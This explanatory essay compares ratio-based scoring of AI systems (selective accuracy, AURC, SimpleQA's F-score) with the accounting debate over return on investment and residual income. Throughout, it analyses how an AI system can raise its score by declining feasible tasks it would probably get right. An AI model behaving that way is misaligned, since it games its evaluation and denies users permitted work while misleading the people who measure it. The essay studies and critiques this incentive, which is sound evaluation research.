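# Ratio-based scoring of AI systems and the incentive to decline feasible tasks

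## Return on investment, residual income and the task at the margin

Many AI systems can decline a task. A chatbot can reply "I don't know", a coding assistant can show no suggestion, and an agent (a system that carries out work over many steps) can turn down a job. Evaluators often score such systems with a ratio, such as correct answers divided by questions answered, or reward divided by steps taken. These ratios are easy to read and expose systems that bluff. But a system can raise its ratio by declining harder tasks, some of which are worth attempting, without getting better at anything.

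Accountants have taught students about a version of this flaw since the 1960s. Large companies often judge the manager of a division by return on investment (ROI), which is the division's profit divided by the capital it uses. A manager who wants a high ROI has a reason to turn down profitable projects that would lower it. The accounting version is simpler than the AI version, but the arithmetic is almost the same.

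### The manager and the 15% project

Suppose a division earns $20m a year on $100m of capital, an ROI of 20%. Capital costs the company 10% a year, counting both the interest that lenders charge and the return that shareholders expect. The manager finds a project that needs $10m and would earn $1.5m a year, a return of 15%. The company should want this project, since the capital would cost only $1m a year. But with the project, the division would earn $21.5m on $110m and its ROI would drop to 19.5%, so a manager whose bonus depends on ROI would lose by accepting it.

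Residual income removes the conflict. It is the division's profit minus a charge for the capital it uses. Without the project, residual income is $20m minus a charge of $10m, or $10m. With the project, it is $21.5m minus $11m, or $10.5m. The $0.5m increase equals the project's annual value to the company.

Biddle, Bowen and Wallace, in *Evidence on EVA®*, a review of research on a trademarked version of residual income, write the measure in a form that makes the difference plain:

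residual income = (rate of return − cost of capital) × capital

The project reduces the spread between ROI and the cost of capital from 10 points to about 9.5, but it increases the capital earning that spread from $100m to $110m. Residual income, the product of the two, therefore rises from $10m to about $10.5m. ROI falls because it reflects the smaller spread but not the additional capital.

So a new project raises ROI only if its return beats the division's current ROI, while it raises residual income whenever its return beats the cost of capital. The company wants any project whose return falls between those two figures, but a manager judged on ROI doesn't. *Divisional performance management*, a teaching article from the accountancy body ACCA, gives a milder case in which a division with an ROI of 15.9% turns down a project that returns 12%, although capital costs only 10%.

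The same incentive applies to projects the division already has. LibreTexts' *Using Residual Income (RI) to Evaluate Performance*, an open textbook chapter, notes that a manager whose division earns a 20% ROI has a reason to shed every investment that yields less than 20%, even if the company requires only 10%. Suppose the division above has $20m of its capital in a product line that earns $2.4m, or 12%. If the manager closes the line and returns the $20m to the company, the division earns $17.6m on $80m. Its ROI rises to 22%, but its residual income falls from $10m to $9.6m.

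The idea of charging a business for its capital is much older than the term "residual income". *Splitting Up Value* (Magni, 2008) quotes Robert Hamilton, who wrote in 1777 that a trader should count his business a losing one if it earns less than his stock would have yielded at common interest. *Does EVA® beat earnings?* (Biddle, Bowen and Wallace) reports that General Motors was using the idea in the 1920s, and that the term came three decades later from General Electric, which judged its own divisions by the measure. Magni finds that the term first appeared in print in David Solomons's 1965 book *Divisional Performance*, where Solomons credited it to General Electric.

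Management accounting courses have taught Solomons's argument ever since. Balachandran (2006), in *How Does Residual Income Affect Investment?*, illustrates it with three projects. The first earns far more than the cost of capital. The second earns less than the first but still more than the cost of capital. The third earns less than the cost of capital but more than the interest rate on the company's debt. A manager with no other investments who wants the highest ROI takes only the first project, and one who wants the highest residual income takes the first and the second. A manager who wants the highest ordinary earnings takes all three, because ordinary earnings deduct interest on debt but not the cost of the shareholders' money. A company that pays managers for earnings therefore invests too much, and one that pays them for ROI may invest too little.

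Once a division has existing investments, whether a manager judged on ROI accepts a new project depends on what those investments already earn, as Balachandran notes. The manager will refuse the 15% project if the division earns 20% and accept it if the division earns 12%, although the project is worth the same half million to the company in both cases.

### What ratios are good for

ROI is still used after sixty years of this criticism, and for good reason. Because it is a percentage, head office can use it to compare units of different size, which ACCA counts as its main advantage. Residual income is an absolute sum. At a 10% cost of capital, a division that earns 11% on $1 billion and one that earns 20% on $100m both have a residual income of $10m. Only the ROIs show that the second manager earns more on each dollar invested.

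Unlike ROI, residual income also requires the cost of capital, which companies find hard to estimate. ACCA adds that in practice they often charge a division only for the debt part of its capital, which sets the required return too low. A division that buys machinery halfway through the year for a new product will also look worse on both measures, because the capital is counted before the revenue comes in.

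Because capital is scarce, a manager is sometimes right to refuse a 15% project when the money could earn more elsewhere. Magni defines the capital charge as an opportunity cost, meaning the income the investor gives up by not choosing the alternative. If another division could earn 18% on the same $10m, the proper charge is 18% and the 15% project should be refused. That hurdle comes from the best alternative use of the money, not from the manager's own 20% average, and there is no general reason for a division's past average to equal the return on the next-best use of new capital.

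This suggests that a ratio is a decent way to compare how well two units use their resources, but a poor guide to whether one of them should do a bit more.

### What firms did when the measure changed

If the textbook argument is right, it should show up in what firms do. *Adopting residual income-based compensation plans* (Wallace, 1997), the best-known early test, compared forty firms that began to use residual income in their pay plans with matched firms that kept plans based on accounting earnings. In their summary of the study, Biddle and colleagues report that new investment fell by 21% at the adopters relative to the controls, while disposals of existing assets rose by 100%. Sales per dollar of assets rose by 14%. Residual income rose by an average of nearly $190m a year relative to the controls, which fits the idea that managers improve what they are measured and rewarded on.

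Investment fell among Wallace's adopters, though a reader might expect a rise from the example of the 15% project. Wallace predicted the fall because he assumed that the adopters had previously used earnings as their measure, and the textbook complaint about earnings is that they encourage too much investment. His study is decent evidence that managers respond to the measure that sets their pay, but it doesn't test the claim that ROI makes them turn good projects away. The fall in investment is also ambiguous because, as Biddle and colleagues point out, managers might have cut projects that earned more than their cost of capital along with the ones that didn't. The adopters also chose to adopt, perhaps because they already expected better years, or while they were restructuring for other reasons.

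Balachandran checked which performance measure each firm had used before adopting residual income. He read the proxy statements in which American companies disclose executive pay, and found 181 firms that added residual income to their pay plans between 1986 and 1998. Of these, 147 had usable financial data. Fifty-six had previously based pay on ROI and 67 on earnings; for the other 24 he couldn't tell. He also checked Wallace's forty firms and could identify the old measure for thirty of them. Twelve had switched from ROI, so the earlier sample had mixed two groups for which the theory predicts opposite effects.

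Balachandran found no change in investment when he pooled his two groups of firms, but the groups differed when he separated them. He measured the yearly change in investment as a share of the firm's assets, and compared it under the old and new pay plans. In the simplest version of the test, that change was 3.0 percentage points higher after the switch at firms that had based pay on ROI, and 3.2 points lower at firms that had based it on earnings. The gap between the groups was five to six points in all five versions of the test and statistically significant in each, though in two of them only at the lenient 10% level.

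The evidence for each group alone is much weaker. The rise in investment among firms that left ROI was statistically significant in only one of the five versions. The data therefore give much stronger support to the claim that the two kinds of firm diverged in investment than to the claim that ROI pay had been holding investment down. A further check, on research and development spending, adds a little support. Under standard accounting rules, this spending lowers earnings, ROI and residual income alike, so switching between these measures gives firms no reason to change it, and Balachandran found that it didn't change.

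He acknowledges that nobody outside the firm can see the projects a manager turned down, so low investment under ROI may mean that the manager refused good projects or that none came along. To partly address this, he looked separately at ROI firms whose returns already exceeded their cost of capital, because in these firms ROI and residual income can disagree about a worthwhile project. The gap appeared there too, significant at the 10% level.

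Later work suggests that residual income often reduces spending overall. *Internal Corporate Governance*, a study of diversified firms that adopted or dropped residual income plans between 1990 and 2009, found that adopters cut investment in their divisions, especially those with below-average growth prospects, and then allocated funds more efficiently. Many firms seem to have used the plans only temporarily. The cuts are consistent with Solomons, because a charge for capital should lead a firm to reject projects that earn less than the charge and accept those that earn more. Which effect is larger depends on how the firm was investing before.

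### From capital to attempts

In the AI version of the argument, attempts replace capital and successes replace profit. A system makes an attempt when it gives an answer or carries out a task that someone then grades as a success or an error. It abstains, or declines, when it leaves an item unattempted, whether by saying "I don't know", refusing or showing nothing. Coverage is the share of items the system attempts. Selective accuracy, the counterpart of ROI, is successes divided by attempts. Selective risk is errors divided by attempts, or one minus selective accuracy.

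The counterpart of residual income is a net score, in which each success earns one point, each error loses L points, and each abstention earns zero. The evaluator can report the total or divide it by the number of items, attempted or not, which stays the same whatever the system does.

Now let a system have C successes in A attempts, and let it consider one more task, at which it would succeed with probability p. If it makes the attempt, its selective accuracy will on average be (C + p)/(A + 1). This exceeds the old value C/A when A(C + p) is greater than C(A + 1). The term AC appears on both sides and cancels, and what remains is

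p > C/A

In words, the attempt raises the ratio only if the system is more likely to succeed at this task than at its average task so far. The net score follows a different rule. The attempt gains one point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so its average gain is p − L(1 − p). That is positive when

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, which corresponds to the cost of capital. It is 50% if an error cancels one success (L = 1), 75% if an error cancels three, and 90% if an error cancels nine. The formula does not include the system's past record. A well-designed classifier uses the same kind of rule to reject uncertain inputs.

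The parallel with residual income is exact. Write s for selective accuracy, and a little algebra turns the net score into

net score = (1 + L) × A × (s − L/(1 + L))

Like residual income, this is a spread multiplied by a volume. Selective accuracy corresponds to the rate of return, the break-even accuracy to the cost of capital, and the number of attempts to the capital. The factor 1 + L only sets the scale.

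Ordinary earnings also have a rough counterpart, which is a score with L set to zero, so that the evaluator counts successes and ignores errors. The break-even probability is then zero. Any attempt with some chance of success raises the expected score, so a system maximizing its score should guess at everything, much as the over-investing manager does when charged nothing for the shareholders' capital. Ratios are appealing partly because they penalize this kind of guessing.

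In an example with L = 1, a system faces 100 tasks. Its chance of success averages 95% on 60 of them and 70% on the other 40.

| Tasks attempted | Successes | Errors | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 easier tasks | 57 | 3 | 60% | 95% | 54 |
| All 100 tasks | 85 | 15 | 100% | 85% | 70 |

The 40 harder tasks bring 28 successes and 12 errors, a net gain of 16 points, but they lower selective accuracy by ten percentage points. They are marginal tasks because their chance of success is above break-even but below the current selective accuracy, just as the 15% project's return was above the cost of capital but below the division's ROI. Declining them is over-abstention, which means declining tasks whose expected net value is positive.

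A system that maximizes the ratio may refuse more than the harder 40 tasks. Suppose it also met a single task at which it was 99% sure of success. To maximize expected selective accuracy, it should attempt only that task, for a ratio of 99% and a net score of 0.98. It would decline the 60 tasks at 95%, just as Balachandran's ROI manager takes the first project and stops. Evaluators seldom see anything so extreme, partly because they tend to look at coverage too, but the ratio itself doesn't prevent it.

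### The opposite error

Scoring by ratio can also reward a weak system for attempting tasks it should decline. Suppose a system succeeds at 40 of the 100 tasks it attempts, with L still at 1. Its selective accuracy is 40% and its net score is −20, so it would have had a higher net score if it had declined everything. It then attempts 100 more tasks and succeeds at 45 of them. Because 45% is higher than 40%, its selective accuracy rises to 42.5%. But its net score falls to −30, since the new tasks add 55 errors and only 45 successes.

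A division can also raise its ROI by accepting a project that returns less than the cost of capital. If the division earns 6% and capital costs 10%, a project that returns 8% will raise its ROI but lose the company 2% of the capital invested in it each year.

Selective accuracy rewards another attempt only if its probability of success exceeds the system's current average. This threshold is too high for a strong system, whose average is above the break-even probability, and too low for a weak one, whose average is below it, so the measure does not reliably encourage caution. Over-abstention is therefore a practical concern for systems that are already fairly good, at least relative to the cost of their errors.

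### When the distortion appears

A ratio can be perfectly harmless. For it to push a system into declining good tasks, the system has to control the denominator. If an exam marks a blank as wrong and divides by the number of questions, declining gains nothing, and the highest percentage goes to whoever has the most successes. Division as such does no damage. In the example above, dividing the net scores by 100 gives 0.54 and 0.70, and attempting everything still comes out ahead. In the same way, if head office fixed the capital of each division once and for all, a manager could raise ROI only by raising profit, and residual income would rise with it. (Where the denominator measures something scarce, such as an agent's time, a ratio can be the right thing to maximise, and a result of the mathematician Werner Dinkelbach turns that aim back into a net score with a price on time.)

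Someone or something also has to optimise the score. Training can do this by rewarding behaviour that raises the ratio. So can a developer who tries several versions of a system and ships the one with the best score, or a system that is told how its answers will count. If a researcher calculates selective accuracy afterwards and nobody acts on it, the figure doesn't change behaviour. It can still mislead readers about which system is more useful, because in the example the system that attempts 60 tasks scores 95% and the one that attempts all 100 scores 85%.

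Finally, the problem arises only if there are marginal tasks and the system can recognise them. If every task had either a 95% or a 20% chance of success, with L = 1, attempting the 95% tasks and declining the 20% tasks would maximise both the ratio and the net score. If the system could not tell which tasks were hard, it could only decline at random, which would not change its expected selective accuracy. The problem grows with the number of tasks between break-even and the system's average success rate, and with the system's ability to identify them, so a system that judges its own chances better can exploit the ratio more.

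### Why abstention alone proves nothing

Abstaining is often the right choice. If the error penalty L rises from 1 to 3, so that one error cancels three successes, the break-even success rate rises to 75%. Attempting the 40 tasks at 70% would then produce 28 successes and 12 errors, and lose 8 points overall. The system that declined all 40 is now correct, although the same behavior counted as over-abstention when L was 1.

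Scoring an abstention as zero is also a choice. If a declined task goes to a person who will probably get it right, declining may be worth perhaps half a point. With a penalty of L = 1 for a wrong answer, an attempt with a 70% chance of success gains only 0.4 points on average, so the system should pass the task on. A high penalty is much easier to justify for a medical question than for a line of code that the programmer will read and can delete in a second.

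Coverage and high selective accuracy therefore can't show, even together, that a system declines too much. That depends on how the system would have done on the tasks it declined. Accountants usually can't find out the equivalent, because a company can't go back and run the projects its managers refused. People who test AI systems can put the declined questions to the system again, require an answer, and grade it. If 70% of the forced answers are right and an error loses one point, the system would have scored higher by attempting all of those questions. If 40% are right, declining them all was better than attempting them all, although some may still have been worth attempting. Forced answers are an imperfect guide, since a system may answer differently when it can't decline, but they are much better evidence about declined tasks than a proxy statement is about refused projects.

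## Classifiers that may decline: risk and coverage

The question of when a machine should decline a task predates today's chatbots by decades. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, such as scanned characters into letters. A classifier with a reject option can also abstain and leave the input to someone else. C. K. Chow worked out how best to use that option in two papers, published in 1957 and 1970.

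### Chow's rule

Chow put a price on rejection. Let a right answer cost nothing, a wrong answer cost 1, and a rejection cost a fixed amount d in between. If the classifier's best guess is right with probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average and rejecting costs d. The classifier should therefore answer only when

p > 1 − d

If the rejection cost d is 0.2, the classifier should answer when its guess has more than an 80% chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same whether that chance is 88% or 96%, so the classifier only has to know whether it exceeds 80%. With two categories, the best guess is right at least half the time, so a rejection cost above 0.5 would mean never rejecting.

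This is the break-even rule for a net score in different units. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates Chow's threshold to three costs. The highest chance of error worth accepting is

(cost of rejecting − cost of being right) / (cost of being wrong − cost of being right)

A net score gives one point for a right answer and zero for a rejection, and subtracts L points for a wrong answer. The ratio is then 1/(1 + L), so the lowest acceptable chance of success is L/(1 + L). A rejection cost of 0.2 corresponds to L = 4.

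Lowering d makes the classifier reject more and err less, but with diminishing returns. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015), a physics paper that builds on Chow's analysis, notes that the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejections equals the rejection threshold d. At d = 0.3, the next inputs rejected have a 30% chance of error, so ten more rejections prevent about three errors. At d = 0.05, ten more rejections prevent about half an error and discard nine or ten correct answers.

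The rule is hard to apply exactly. It requires knowing the classifier's true chance of being right, which *Abstaining Classification* calls impossible in practice. It also requires a value for d, and El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) report in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that critics often fault cost models because the cost of a rejection can be hard or impossible to determine.

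### Ten predictions in order of confidence

When the cost is missing, an evaluator can still report coverage and selective risk separately and show how one changes with the other. El-Yaniv and Wiener call this relationship the risk-coverage trade-off. If the classifier attaches a confidence score to each answer, the evaluator can draw the trade-off as a curve.

Suppose a classifier labels ten test inputs, and the evaluator ranks its answers from most to least confident. The fourth, ninth and tenth answers are wrong. The evaluator first sets the confidence threshold to accept only the top answer, then lowers it to accept one more answer at a time. The last column gives the net score with L = 1.

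| Answers accepted | Newest answer | Errors so far | Selective risk | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0% | 2 |
| 3 | right | 0 | 0% | 3 |
| 4 | wrong | 1 | 25% | 2 |
| 5 | right | 1 | 20% | 3 |
| 6 | right | 1 | 16.7% | 4 |
| 7 | right | 1 | 14.3% | 5 |
| 8 | right | 1 | 12.5% | 6 |
| 9 | wrong | 2 | 22.2% | 5 |
| 10 | wrong | 3 | 30% | 4 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. As coverage increases, the curve jumps at each error and then falls gradually as correct answers lower the error rate.

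A developer who chose one threshold to minimize selective risk would accept three answers or fewer, but the net score is highest when the developer accepts eight. Accepting three instead of eight avoids one wrong answer but loses four right ones.

El-Yaniv and Wiener define risk as the average loss on accepted inputs, which means dividing by coverage, so a classifier that rejects everything has an undefined risk of 0/0. They nonetheless remark that rejecting everything "trivially" achieves zero risk. This convention is generous because it gives a classifier that never answers the same risk as a perfect one. An evaluator could as easily set the risk at 100% when no inputs are accepted, and there would be no data to decide between the two.

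Requiring zero risk can leave a learner unable to answer any input. El-Yaniv and Wiener study problems without noise, where some rule in a known set labels every input correctly. A learner can guarantee zero errors by answering only where all the rules that fit its training data agree. If the set of rules is finite, coverage approaches 100% as training examples accumulate. But for linear classifiers, which separate categories with a straight boundary, they prove that under some distributions of inputs, any learner with this guarantee must reject everything.

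### Choosing a point on the curve

A more practical approach is to cap the selective risk and answer as many inputs as the cap allows. Franc, Prusa and Voracek trace this approach, called the bounded-improvement model, to a 2005 paper by Pietraszek and work out its optimal strategies in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021). Geifman and El-Yaniv made it usable with already trained networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Their algorithm takes a risk target, a confidence score and a sample of labeled inputs, and uses binary search to find a confidence threshold that meets the target with high probability.

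A cap prevents the worst over-abstention, since the classifier has to seek coverage once it meets the target, but it doesn't value each input on its own. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, 60 have a 95% chance of success and 40 have a 70% chance. Under a 10% cap on selective risk, a system can attempt the 60 easier tasks and 15 of the harder ones, for an expected 7.5 errors in 75 attempts. If L is 1, all 40 harder tasks are worth attempting, but the cap excludes 25 of them. If L is 3, none of the harder tasks is worth attempting, but the cap still allows 15. The number allowed is the same in both cases because it depends on how much room the easier tasks leave under the cap, not on L.

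The opposite approach is to cap abstentions. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends this when nobody can set a precise penalty for abstaining but the rejected inputs go into a queue of limited capacity. For example, a hospital might have enough specialists to read only 20% of its scans. The classifier then has to answer the other 80%, and minimizing selective risk does no harm because the denominator can't shrink any further. According to El-Yaniv and Wiener, the right model depends on the application, so the question of which is right in general is ill-defined.

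### The area under the curve

Researchers who develop confidence scores often don't have an application in mind, so they want one number for the whole curve. The usual choice is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all coverages. A lower AURC is better. In the table, the average of the ten selective risks is 14.1%.

AURC removes the developer's choice of threshold, and with it the simplest way to exploit selective risk. But Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) found in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the changing denominator still gives too much weight to errors in the highest-ranked answers. An error in the top-ranked answer adds 100 percentage points to the selective risk when the classifier accepts one answer, 50 when it accepts two, 33 when it accepts three, and so on. With 1,000 test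 inputs, that error adds about eleven times as much to AURC as one in the middle of the ranking.

As a result, AURC can improve when a classifier gets worse. Suppose classifier A labels ten inputs and gets its most and least confident answers wrong, while classifier B gets its fourth, fifth and sixth most confident answers wrong. A is more accurate, at 80% against 70%. A also ranks its answers slightly better, since it gives the right answer more confidence in 50% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer, against 43% for B. Yet B has the lower, and so better, AURC, at 25.9% against 30.3%.

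AURC gives confident errors the most weight because it divides by small numbers, and no one chose those weights for a reason. Confident errors may be the most dangerous, which would justify weighting them more heavily, but then the evaluator should say how much worse they are.

Traub and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. A method built on the DeepGamblers training scheme had higher accuracy and a better ranking than one based on Monte Carlo dropout, which measures uncertainty by running a network repeatedly with parts switched off, but the dropout method had the better AURC. Four confident errors, out of the DeepGamblers classifier's 446, caused the peaks in its selective risk over about the first quarter of the coverage range. Both methods made their most confident errors on photographs that were highly ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC partly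 measured faults in the test set.

### Dividing errors by all items

Their remedy is to stop dividing by attempts. Generalized risk is errors divided by all items, attempted or not. In the table it is 10% from the fourth answer to the eighth, and it reaches 30% when the classifier answers everything. The average over all coverages is the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), for which Traub and colleagues derive a compact formula:

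AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

Accuracy here is the share of right answers at full coverage. AUROC measures the quality of the ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. For the ten predictions, accuracy is 0.7, and 17 of the 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer are in the right order. The first term is then 0.04 and the second 0.045, so the AUGRC is 0.085. The second term remains even when the ranking is perfect, because a classifier that has to answer everything still makes its errors.

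AUGRC always falls when accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same. Classifier A has an AUGRC of 0.10 and classifier B has 0.165, so A correctly ranks as the better classifier. Under AUGRC, an error in first place counts only about twice as much as one in the middle.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets by both AURC and AUGRC. They resampled each test set 500 times and averaged the ranks. The top three differed between the measures on five of the six datasets, but on only three when the ranks were computed once on each original test set. Some scores moved several places. On CIFAR-10, the DeepGamblers score rose from eighth under AURC to third under AUGRC, while a rival score based on dropout fell from fifth to seventh. These results show that the choice of measure can change which method looks best to a researcher, but not that anyone built a classifier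 that declined too much because of AURC.

### What generalized risk rewards at one threshold

Generalized risk alone doesn't solve the over-abstention problem, and at a single threshold it is a worse target than selective risk. Each abstention either removes an error or leaves generalized risk unchanged, so declining never raises it. In the example, the classifier can cut its generalized risk from 30% to 10% by dropping its last two answers, and to zero by dropping seven. It can then drop the three remaining answers, which are correct, and stay at zero. Selective risk would at least rise if a classifier declined easy inputs and kept hard ones.

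AUGRC averages over every level of coverage, from none to all, so the classifier's own threshold doesn't affect the score and a cautious setting can't improve it. This suits research on confidence scores. But a deployed classifier has one threshold, and a good AUGRC doesn't show whether that threshold is sensible. Traub and colleagues treat these as separate tasks, and still recommend selective risk for telling a patient how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong.

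The other protection is to give right answers a value. A little algebra gives

net score per item = coverage − (1 + L) × generalized risk

so declining a right answer now costs something, because it reduces coverage. With eight answers accepted and L = 1, this is 0.8 − 2 × 0.1, or 0.6 per item. Chow's cost amounts to the same thing. El-Yaniv and Wiener write it as d times the share of inputs rejected, plus what Traub and colleagues would later call generalized risk. If d is 1/(1 + L), the threshold that minimizes this cost also maximizes the net score. Generalized risk is therefore a reasonable half of a score. It goes wrong when an evaluator uses it alone and leaves out the charge for abstaining.

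### Comparing language models at the same coverage

Language models are harder to compare because many of them decline on their own, without a threshold that an evaluator can move. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives fewer wrong answers (0.05% of all questions, compared with 8%) but also fewer right ones (4.95%, compared with 72%). These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

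They argue that no single score over all questions can settle this, because every such score has to give abstention a value. Plain accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, the hallucination rate (their name for generalized risk) counts it as a right one, and accuracy minus the hallucination rate (the net score with L = 1) counts it as halfway between the two. Under any of these, a model's score can change just because it abstains more or less. For instance, withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate. Accuracy on attempted questions avoids giving abstention a value, but it ignores the lost coverage.

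Their solution is to compare selective risk at matched coverage. If a model trained to abstain answers 70% of questions, the evaluator adjusts the other model's confidence threshold until it also answers 70%, then compares the error rates. At equal coverage, selective risk, generalized risk and the net score all rank the models the same way, whatever the value of L.

Matching also makes it possible to find out where an advantage comes from. Zhang and colleagues start from a model that answers everything and has an error rate r₀. After a method for abstaining brings its coverage down to c, the selective risk is

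r₀/c − answering gain − (1 − c)/c × distinguishing ability

The answering gain is the number of wrong answers the method corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. Distinguishing ability is the share of declined questions that the original model would have got wrong. In the ten-prediction example, r₀ is 30%. At 80% coverage, both declined answers are wrong, so distinguishing ability is 100%, and the answering gain is zero. The formula gives 37.5% − 25% = 12.5%, as in the table.

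Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL, a method that uses reinforcement learning to teach a model both to answer and to abstain. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, an average of 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. The figure for a simple threshold on the original model's probabilities was 59.5%. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning, did about as well as TruthRL at 84.6%, and TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers.

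That suggested training a model only for accuracy and leaving abstention to a separate threshold, an approach called TAPS. When the confidence score came from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, TAPS had a selective risk 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL on average and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came from one model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two, TruthRL was ahead by 0.3 points. The two methods seem about equal on this evidence, except that TAPS's coverage can be changed without retraining.

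Their results also include a case where the raw ratio is misleading. The table compares TruthRL with R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to say whether it is sure. Both methods start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and are tested on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. The net scores, with L = 1, are calculated from the published coverage and risk.

| Method | Coverage | Selective risk | TAPS at the same coverage | Net score per 100 questions |
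|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 48.6% | 12.2% | 7.6% | 36.7 |
| TruthRL | 72.7% | 16.2% | 17.6% | 49.1 |

R-Tuning has lower selective risk than TruthRL because it answered so few questions. When each is compared with TAPS at its own coverage, R-Tuning does much worse than TAPS and TruthRL does slightly better.

### When a stated penalty is more useful

Matched coverage is better for finding out whether a training method improved a model's judgment. It also works when people disagree about how heavily to penalize errors. But a deployer can't use it to decide how often a model should answer, and it requires at least one system whose coverage the evaluator can adjust. Zhang and colleagues note that adding a threshold to a model that already abstains can only lower its coverage, because there is no answer to recover when the model has declined.

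A deployer who knows how harmful an error is should use the net score. The score does assign abstention a value, as Zhang and colleagues object, but the deployer chooses that value openly and can change it. Their example of random withholding is also a weaker objection to the net score. If a model is right 70% of the time and L is 1, withholding half its answers at random halves its expected net score. Random withholding would raise the score only if the model's accuracy were below break-even, and a deployer would then be right to want fewer answers.

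A rough estimate of how many right answers an error should cancel is often enough to choose between two models. Of the two imaginary models, the one that answers 80% of questions has the higher net score unless an error cancels more than about 8.4 right answers. R-Tuning and TruthRL score equally when an error cancels about 3.1. A deployer can calculate these thresholds from each model's coverage and selective risk, and then only has to judge whether an error in their application should cancel more right answers than the threshold.

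## SimpleQA: accuracy on attempted questions, the F-score and a penalty for errors

In October 2024 OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that language models may answer or decline. OpenAI reported accuracy on attempted questions and combined it with accuracy on all questions into an F-score. It also suggested a net score, which penalizes errors, as an alternative without a loophole. The tested models rank differently under these measures.

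### How SimpleQA grades an answer

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI's trainers wrote questions for SimpleQA that had one undisputed answer, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). A second trainer answered each question independently, and the question stayed in the set only if the two agreed. The question's writer also looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept the question only if at least one was wrong. SimpleQA is therefore probably harder than most of what people ask a chatbot.

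Another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names only Weghorst is correct, and one that names both Virgil van Dijk and Weghorst is incorrect. Advice to look it up on the web counts as not attempted.

"Correct" is the share of all questions the model got right, and "correct given attempted" is selective accuracy. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower figure. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions as possible while minimizing wrong answers. Those aims conflict on every question the model is unsure about, and the description doesn't specify how many additional correct answers would justify one more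 wrong answer.

### Eight models in 2024

The table gives the published results in percent. The last column is the net score per 100 questions with L = 1, calculated from those results.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct given attempted | F-score | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 47.0 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
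| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 44.5 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 36.9 | 39.6 | 38.8 | 29.3 | −13.4 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 11.3 | 9.4 | −55.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 75.0 | 22.9 | 9.2 | −13.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.7 | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 75.3 | 20.6 | 8.2 | −14.5 |

OpenAI's GPT-4o got more questions right than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has the higher F-score. But Claude declined 35% of the questions and was right more often on those it attempted, at 44.5% against 38.0%. (The 38.0% is probably a mistake, since 38.2 right answers in 99.0 attempts is 38.6%, which also fits GPT-4o's F-score.) Claude has the higher net score because GPT-4o's 9.3 extra right answers per 100 questions came with 24.7 extra wrong ones. GPT-4o would have the higher net score only if each error canceled less than about 0.38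 of a right answer.

All eight net scores are negative, so a program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would score zero and beat every model in the table. The scores are negative because every model's selective accuracy is below 50%, the break-even probability when L is 1. The trainers had picked questions that similar models got wrong, so negative scores don't mean the models were useless. The net scores also apply a penalty that wasn't in place when the models answered.

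With an error penalty of L = 1, selective accuracy rewards over-abstention only in a model that is right on more than half its attempts, and these models' averages were still too low for that. GPT-4o, for example, could have raised both its selective accuracy and its net score by declining questions on which it had a 20% chance of being right.

### When a guess raises the F-score

To see what the F-score rewards, let C be the number of right answers, A the number of attempts and N the number of all questions. The harmonic mean of C/N and C/A is

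F = 2C/(N + A)

One more attempt raises A by one whether the answer is right or wrong, and leaves N alone. If the chance of success is p, the expected F-score becomes 2(C + p)/(N + A + 1). That is higher than before when p is greater than C/(N + A), which is half the old F-score:

p > F/2

Since F can't exceed 100%, this threshold can't exceed 50%. A model that maximizes the F-score will therefore never decline a question worth attempting at L = 1. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, the F-score is 71% for the system that attempts the 60 easier ones and 85% for the system that attempts them all. Like the net score, and unlike selective accuracy, it ranks the system that attempts every task higher.

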